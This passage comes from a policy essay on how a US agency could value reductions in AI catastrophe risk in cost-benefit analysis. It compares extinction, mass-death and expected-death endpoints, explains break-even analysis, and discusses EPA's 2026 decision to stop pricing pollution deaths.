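They would spend this money mainly on refuges, where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. The $5 is only an illustration. In one survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American thought the world should spend 11 percent of its income on reducing extinction risks. Applied to Jones's figure of $85,000 in output per American, that is about $9,350 a year each.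 But respondents were saying what the world should spend, without having to pay it themselves, and the low priority that others gave extinction suggests they wouldn't pay nearly that much.

Altruism would have to be strong to change the result for most rules. Reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 is worth $1,420 to each American for their own safety. If each would pay another $50 for humanity to continue, the total benefit rises by only 3.5 percent, from $483 billion to $500 billion. The survey would also have to separate the two motives, or the agency would count some people's fear for their own lives twice.

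Shulman and Thornley think little would be lost by counting only present lives, because the measures that best protect future generations mostly save enough people alive today to justify their cost. Each measure also leaves less risk for the next to remove. For example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads, and a 10 percent chance that it then ends civilization. Halving either probability lowers the overall risk from 1 to 0.5 percent, but halving the other as well removes only another 0.25 percentage points.

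Toby Ord argues that people can believe everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still think there are limits to what a government may force its citizens to sacrifice for future generations. Most people already accept such limits on what they owe to foreigners. Some may also care about extinction because of the past, believing that no generation should break a chain that goes back thousands of generations. Ord proposes that the world raise its spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of a percent of its output, with 1 percent as a possible longer-term target.

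Ord also doubts that present lives justify as much spending as Shulman and Thornley claim. The whole package only narrowly passes a cost-benefit test on their cautious figures, so its less effective parts would probably fail if an agency assessed them separately. The package would be worth about a twenty-fifth as much to Britain as to the United States, because Britain has a fifth as many people and a much lower official value of life. Thornley replies that the cautious figures understate the benefits, and that more reasonable assumptions could justify each part.

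Ord's position on the limits to sacrifice is philosophically stronger. But a government agency needs to know how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending. Thornley points out that neither a limit on sacrifice nor other reasons for caring about extinction, such as a duty to past generations, provide that number.

### Why "existential catastrophe" is hard to define

An agency might try to include the loss of the future by choosing existential catastrophe as its endpoint. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) examines several definitions of the term and finds difficulties with each. She starts with the extinction of the human species. That is bound to happen eventually, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. Humans might also evolve into another species without any disaster, so she changes the definition to "the premature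 extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

This version still leaves out a permanent totalitarian regime and a war after which a few survivors live at subsistence level forever. Like Bostrom's definition, it also excludes the case where sentient AI systems kill every human and then flourish. Greaves thinks that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, but a US regulator could hardly leave the death of every American out of its endpoint.

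Another approach is to define the catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's value. Nobody could then be sure at the time whether one had happened. A dictatorship that looked permanent would not qualify if it collapsed after 50 years. Even helping a stranger across the road could qualify if it led, through some unforeseeable chain of births, to a tyranny a century later.

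Greaves therefore turns to a definition based on expected value, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if it greatly lowers the expected value of the future. Analysts can apply this definition without waiting to see how the future turns out, but two of them can still disagree about whether an event qualifies because they use different probabilities or different ethics. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible will usually regard early extinction as an immense loss. Someone who thinks an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody may count only the harm to the people who die. Others give so much weight to preventing suffering, or to the harm humans do to animals, that they doubt extinction would be bad overall.

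Forecasters can't estimate the probability of the event until someone answers these questions, although philosophers can work with a definition that leaves them open. An agency that chose the answers would be settling a moral dispute through its choice of definition.

### What a count of deaths can show about extinction

If an agency defines the endpoint by deaths, it can count the people whom extinction would kill without settling the dispute over whether the unborn matter. But the same total can come from very different dangers. An expected mortality share of 3 percent could mean a 30 percent chance that a tenth of humanity dies, or a 3 percent chance that everyone dies and no future generations are born.

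The agency also cannot properly value a measure that mainly helps a few people survive. Suppose refuges turned a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction into an equal chance of a catastrophe that killed 99 percent of people. They would save 340 Americans in expectation, which the agency would value at about $4.8 billion. It would value preventing the remaining deaths at another $478 billion. If the survivors were almost certain to recover, Parfit would consider the refuges far more valuable than preventing the remaining deaths.

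## Choosing an endpoint and reporting what it leaves out

An agency must choose an endpoint before it can fill in the benefit formula. It could price extinction alone, a single threshold such as the death of a tenth of humanity, or expected deaths over all outcomes. It could also report several endpoints side by side. The choice affects which forecasts the agency can use, how easily it could double-count deaths, what it leaves out, and how well the analysis would hold up in court.

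### Four possible endpoints

Courts would expect the agency to show its reasoning whichever endpoint it chose. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing* (2023), a federal appeals court found that a rule's "insignificant benefits" bore no rational relationship to its financial and privacy costs. Later that year, in a case against the Securities and Exchange Commission, the same court said that an agency has to identify benefits that bear a rational relationship to a rule's costs. Graham and Noe take *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) as a sign that agencies will have to do more than assert that a rule does more good than harm. An agency regulating AI would therefore have to explain how it got from a survey answer to a death toll and why it trusts the survey.

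Extinction is the easiest endpoint to explain, because its probability is also each person's chance of dying in it and nobody can be counted twice. Many forecasts of it are also available. But the tournament's AI experts gave it only a 3 percent chance, against 12 percent for mass death, so an analysis of extinction alone would ignore three-quarters of the catastrophes they expect. The resulting estimate is too low, which can help the agency in court. If a rule's benefits exceed its costs when only extinction is counted, a challenger gains nothing by disputing how many people a lesser disaster would kill. The challenger would attack the 3 percent instead, and the agency would have little besides the forecasters' reasoning to defend it.

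The 10 percent threshold has the newest data, from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, but the agency would have to choose an average death toll. A judge could fairly ask why it assumed that a tenth of people would die rather than half, and the published forecasts don't contain an answer. The agency would also have a hard time justifying why it ignored every disaster below the threshold.

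Expected deaths fit the benefit formula exactly. The measure includes every death, whatever the size of the disaster, and counts each one once as long as the outcomes on the analyst's list don't overlap. No large survey has published the forecasts needed to calculate it. The institute could collect them by asking each panelist to divide 100 points among ranges of death tolls, from no deaths to everyone dying, much as Saeri and colleagues did for smaller harms. Until somebody does, an agency has to work out bounds from existing thresholds and defend each assumption it makes.

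If the agency reports each endpoint in its own row, it can use every forecast as published, without converting them to one unit. But a reader who added up the rows would count some people twice, and a court looking for a comparison of benefits with costs wouldn't find a total.

The most defensible approach seems to be for the agency to price only expected deaths, show how much of that total comes from extinction, and list loss of control alongside it without a price. With today's forecasts, the agency would have to use the lower bound on expected deaths as its main estimate and also report the upper bound.

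### One rule under each endpoint

Suppose a rule removes a hundredth of the risk from AI, whatever that risk is. All 340 million Americans are equally exposed, a statistical life is worth $14.2 million, and the analyst doesn't discount. If AI were certain to kill everyone, the rule would be worth about $48 trillion, so each percentage point of expected mortality share is worth about $0.48 trillion. The tournament's median forecasts for 2100 then give these benefits:

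| What the agency prices | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only (3% and 0.38%) | $1.4 trillion | $0.18 trillion |
| Death of more than a tenth of people (12% and 2.13%), if exactly a tenth die | $0.58 trillion | $0.10 trillion |
| The same event, if everyone dies | $5.8 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| Expected deaths, lower bound (3.9% and 0.56%) | $1.9 trillion | $0.27 trillion |

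The experts' 12 percent gives a figure of either $0.58 trillion or $5.8 trillion. The smaller figure conflicts with their other answer, because their 3 percent for extinction is worth $1.4 trillion by itself. The larger is possible only if nearly every disaster that passes the threshold kills nearly everyone. Together, the two answers narrow the range to between $1.9 trillion and $5.8 trillion, but the top of that range is still three times the bottom.

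The estimates in the table run from $0.10 trillion to $5.8 trillion, a ratio of about 56. The assumed death toll accounts for a factor of 10 and the choice of forecasters for a factor of 5.6. If the agency drops the reading in which exactly a tenth die and uses the lower bound, the choice of endpoint matters less than the choice of forecasters. Moving from extinction alone to expected deaths then raises the experts' figure by about 30 percent and the superforecasters' by a little under half, while switching from one group of forecasters to the other changes either figure by a factor of seven or eight.

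Even with only one threshold, the values for the 2026 panel span a tenfold range. The panel's 10 percent estimate for rapid progress is worth between $0.48 trillion and $4.8 trillion, and its 2 percent estimate for slow progress is worth between $0.10 trillion and $0.97 trillion.

Adding rows would be a mistake even when each row is sound. If the agency added the experts' $1.4 trillion for extinction to the $0.58 trillion for mass death, it would get about $2.0 trillion instead of $1.9 trillion, because it would count a tenth of the extinction deaths twice. If it added the extinction figure to the $5.8 trillion, it would count all of the extinction deaths twice.

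Discounting could change the estimate as much as anything in the table. If the deaths came 30 years from now, a 7 percent discount rate would reduce the experts' $1.9 trillion to about $0.25 trillion, slightly less than the superforecasters' undiscounted figure. A 3 percent rate would reduce the experts' figure to $0.78 trillion.

Without discounting, even the smallest benefit in the table is about 20 times the cost of a $5 billion rule, so the choice of endpoint wouldn't affect whether the rule passed a cost-benefit test. The result depends much more on the assumption that the rule removes a hundredth of the risk, and no one has evidence for that figure. If the rule removed a ten-thousandth instead, the benefit would be $19 billion using the experts' lower bound, so the rule would still pass, but it would fail using the superforecasters' lower bound, which gives $2.7 billion.

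### Working backward from the cost

In break-even analysis, the analyst starts from a rule's cost and calculates how large the benefit would have to be to match it, without assuming how well the rule works. OMB recommends this in the 2003 Circular for rules with important effects that an agency can't quantify. The agency asks "How small could the value of the non-quantified benefits be" before the rule stops being worthwhile.

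A $5 billion rule has to prevent $5 billion ÷ $14.2 million, or about 352 deaths in expectation. Spread over 340 million people, that is a cut in each person's risk of death of about one in a million. The endpoint determines what this means for the chance of a catastrophe:

- If the catastrophe is extinction, its probability also has to fall by about one in a million.
- If the catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of people, its probability has to fall ten times as much, by about one in 100,000.

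These figures are for a total cost of $5 billion. A rule that cost $5 billion every year for a decade would have to achieve ten times as much.

An official can then calculate how much of the risk the $5 billion rule would have to remove to justify its cost. The answer is about 1 part in 38,000 with the experts' expected mortality share of 3.9 percent, and about 1 part in 5,400 with the superforecasters' 0.56 percent. Both look easy to achieve. But with Fodor's estimate of 0.0005 percent, and assuming that everyone dies, the rule would have to remove about a fifth of the risk, which is a lot to expect of one regulation.

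This is useful because people who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree on how much the rule has to reduce it. But it doesn't show that the rule will achieve that reduction. A reduction of one in a million is far too small to observe, so an agency could claim it for almost any AI safety rule. To make the claim credible, the agency would need to describe how the rule prevents deaths, for instance by stopping a company from releasing a model that can help design a virus, and then estimate how often that situation would arise and how often the rule would work.

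A rule could also raise the chance of a catastrophe. If licensing requirements drove some developers to countries with weaker oversight, the increase might be a few in a million, enough to cancel the benefit. When the required improvement is this small, an agency has to be more careful about whether a rule raises or lowers the risk than about the exact size of the effect.

Security agencies have used the method because they also face rare disasters with unknown probabilities. In 2007, the Department of Homeland Security proposed standards for state driver's licenses under the REAL ID Act, at a cost of about $17.2 billion over ten years, discounted at 7 percent. The department said it couldn't put a dollar value on the extra security by standard methods, so it calculated how much the licenses would have to lower the yearly chance of an attack like the one on September 11, 2001, to justify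 their cost. The answer varied sixfold depending on how the department defined the harm. It was 3.6 percentage points if the department counted only the immediate losses from such an attack, $63.9 billion, and 0.61 points if it included longer-run losses, for a total of $374.7 billion.

Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told senators that year that the department's own analysis helped show that the program would cost more than it was worth. He argued that identity checks do little to stop a determined attacker. The department's figures can't be used to test that objection, because they describe only what the licenses would have to achieve to justify their cost. They are also hard to interpret without an estimate of how likely an attack was to begin with. If the chance of such an attack was 0.5 percent a year, the licenses wouldn't have paid for themselves on either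 figure, even if they had prevented every attack.

The Justice Department's analysis of its prison rape rule was more persuasive because it had a baseline. The rule could break even by preventing less than 1 percent of the abuse that the department estimated was already happening. For AI, the baseline is a forecast, and forecasts differ by a factor of thousands.

### Effects without a price

In the 2003 Circular, OMB tells agencies to put a dollar value on an effect if they can. If they can't, they should explain why and report whatever numbers they have in other units, such as deaths or tons of pollution. If they have no numbers, they should describe the effect and discuss how strong the evidence is. OMB also asks for "a summary table that lists all the unquantified benefits and costs", in which the agency highlights the ones it considers most important. It suggests judging importance by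 how certain, large and reversible each effect is.

If an unpriced effect changes which option the agency chooses, the agency must explain why and can include details such as when the effect would occur, how likely it is and whom it would affect. OMB acknowledges that the option with the largest monetized net benefit isn't always the most efficient. It also asks for a formal analysis of uncertainty, with probability distributions where possible, for any rule with an annual economic effect above $1 billion. A rule against AI catastrophe would very likely exceed that threshold, so a single median forecast wouldn't be enough.

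In the 2023 version of Circular A-4, OMB went slightly further. It wanted the table and discussion of unpriced effects "placed prominently" so that policymakers and the public would consider them, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The draft had also warned that relying on a materially incomplete monetized analysis could be misleading. OMB dropped that warning from the final text but kept a milder one, that such an analysis might be an inadequate guide to the best option. The 2023 version no longer applies, but an agency can still put the table near the front.

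For an AI rule, the table might look like this:

| Unpriced effect | Forecast without the rule | Can people reverse it? | Why it has no price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of human control that people survive | Somewhere from 0 to 5%. The AI researchers' median of 5% also includes extinction | No, by definition | There is no good survey of what people would pay to avoid it |
| Authoritarian government in the United States | Roughly 7% by 2040 if AI progress is rapid, including regimes that don't last and causes other than AI | Sometimes | Surveys have priced free elections, but not the other freedoms |
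| No future generations, because of extinction | 3% by 2100 (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) | No | People disagree about whether never being born is a loss |

The first row covers only the survivors, so it doesn't overlap with the priced deaths. The loss in the third row would also result from extinction, but it is separate from the deaths, and the agency should say so. The second row could overlap with the first if an authoritarian government ruled through AI systems that nobody controlled.

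The forecast for loss of control is very vague. The AI safety leaders' 25 percent estimate is no better, since it also includes extinction. Leaving the range as it is and asking forecasters a better question would be more honest.

A break-even figure would make the row more informative. Suppose the $5 billion rule saved no lives but lowered the chance of losing control to AI by 1 in 100,000. It would be worth its cost if living without control is at least about a tenth as bad as dying. Readers who think the loss is as bad as a severe injury, which is valued at about a quarter of a death, would approve the rule, while those who expect to live comfortably under AI control would reject it. The agency can report the break-even figure without choosing between these views.

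### How EPA treated deaths it stopped pricing

An agency can follow these instructions and still find that readers look only at the dollar total. This happened to the Environmental Protection Agency in January 2026, when it set new limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone and fine particles (PM2.5), both of which are associated with early death.

For decades, EPA had estimated how many deaths its air rules would prevent and multiplied them by the value of a statistical life. It announced that it would stop putting a price on the benefits of reducing either pollutant in EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which it released with the turbine rule on January 12. When it proposed the rule in 2024, it had valued the long-term health benefits at up to $670 million, according to Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration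 of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The final analysis has no such figure. (The proposal was also stricter than the final rule, so the $670 million doesn't measure what the final rule achieved or gave up.)

EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It listed uncertainties at every step, including how strongly pollution affects health, whether there is a safe level, and how to value a death. It especially criticized the shortcut of multiplying each ton of pollution by an average benefit. A ton released near a city harms more people than one released in a desert, and weather and chemistry differ from place to place, so a national average can be badly wrong for a particular rule. EPA also thought the uncertainty had grown as the air became cleaner, and questioned whether it should count benefits in places that already met national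 standards. It said it would keep estimating emissions in tons and return to dollar values once it was "confident enough in the modeling".

Only the effect on industry was still measured in dollars. At a 3 percent discount rate, the stricter parts of the rule cost $19.4 million. A looser limit for some large, efficient turbines saves operators between $53.2 million and $106.4 million, mostly in fuel. The summary table therefore shows a net saving of $33.8 million to $87.0 million. The efficient turbines emit more nitrogen oxides than the ones EPA expects them to replace. EPA acknowledges this harm in a short paragraph but doesn't subtract it from the net saving in the table.

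A break-even calculation would have shown that, at $14.2 million per death, a saving of $33.8 million to $87.0 million equals about two to six deaths. An official could then have asked whether the whole rule, including its stricter parts, would cause more deaths than that over the turbines' lifetimes. EPA's doubts about its models might have made this hard to answer, but readers would have known that the decision depended on it.

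The most detailed criticism is in Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. The research institute points out that EPA had long reported ranges as well as single estimates. EPA's software produces a probability distribution for both the number of health effects and their value, and the agency had worked with OMB to survey experts on how strongly fine particles affect death rates. Outside scientific panels had repeatedly reviewed and supported these methods. On clean areas, the institute replies that a national standard is a policy decision about an acceptable margin of safety, and that most of the evidence shows people still benefit when pollution falls below it.

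Resources for the Future also objects that EPA treated costs and benefits differently. Costs are uncertain too, since companies often find cheaper ways to comply than regulators expect, but EPA kept its dollar estimates of costs and discussed their uncertainty in a few lines. This seems to be the strongest point against the decision. If uncertainty justifies leaving out benefits, it should also justify leaving out costs, and an analysis with only costs is biased against any rule that saves lives. The institute's researchers had found the same bias when they studied rules that the first Trump administration considered repealing. Repealing a 2016 rule on oil and gas emissions looked worthwhile when they counted only the savings to industry, but harmful once they included the lost benefits.

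EPA spokeswoman Brigit Hirsch told reporters, "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact." Carrier Management published her statement with a response from Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's use of the value of a statistical life. He called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented" and warned that it would undermine the case for health and safety rules in general. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that opposed the rule, said the change would let EPA ignore the lives saved and hospital visits avoided.

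Hirsch is right that an agency can value something without pricing it. The 2003 Circular allows this, and President Clinton's order on regulatory analysis describes some effects as "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". But under the Circular, an agency that can't price deaths should still report how many it expects, if it can. When EPA stopped reporting benefits in dollars, it gave tons of emissions and a description of the diseases instead of the number of deaths, which leaves readers little to weigh against a saving in dollars. The decision shows that an agency can remove what is often the largest benefit of its air rules by declaring it too uncertain. It doesn't prove that EPA would have chosen different limits if it had priced the deaths, since the administration wanted looser rules anyway.

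The same argument would be much easier to make about AI. Researchers have studied fine particles for decades and can compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier places, but nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe. If every agency had to be as confident in its models as EPA now wants to be, none could put a dollar value on the deaths that an AI rule might prevent. EPA's decision doesn't bind other agencies, but Resources for the Future expects EPA's arguments to spread and to lead to changes in Circular A-4.

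An agency that wanted its AI rule to survive a change of administration would therefore have reason to publish the expected deaths and the break-even figure next to the dollar benefit. A later administration that rejected the dollar value placed on each death would still have to explain why it thought the rule would prevent fewer than 352 deaths. The court decisions that Graham and Noe describe would help, because an agency has to consider all relevant factors when it repeals a rule, as it does when it writes one.
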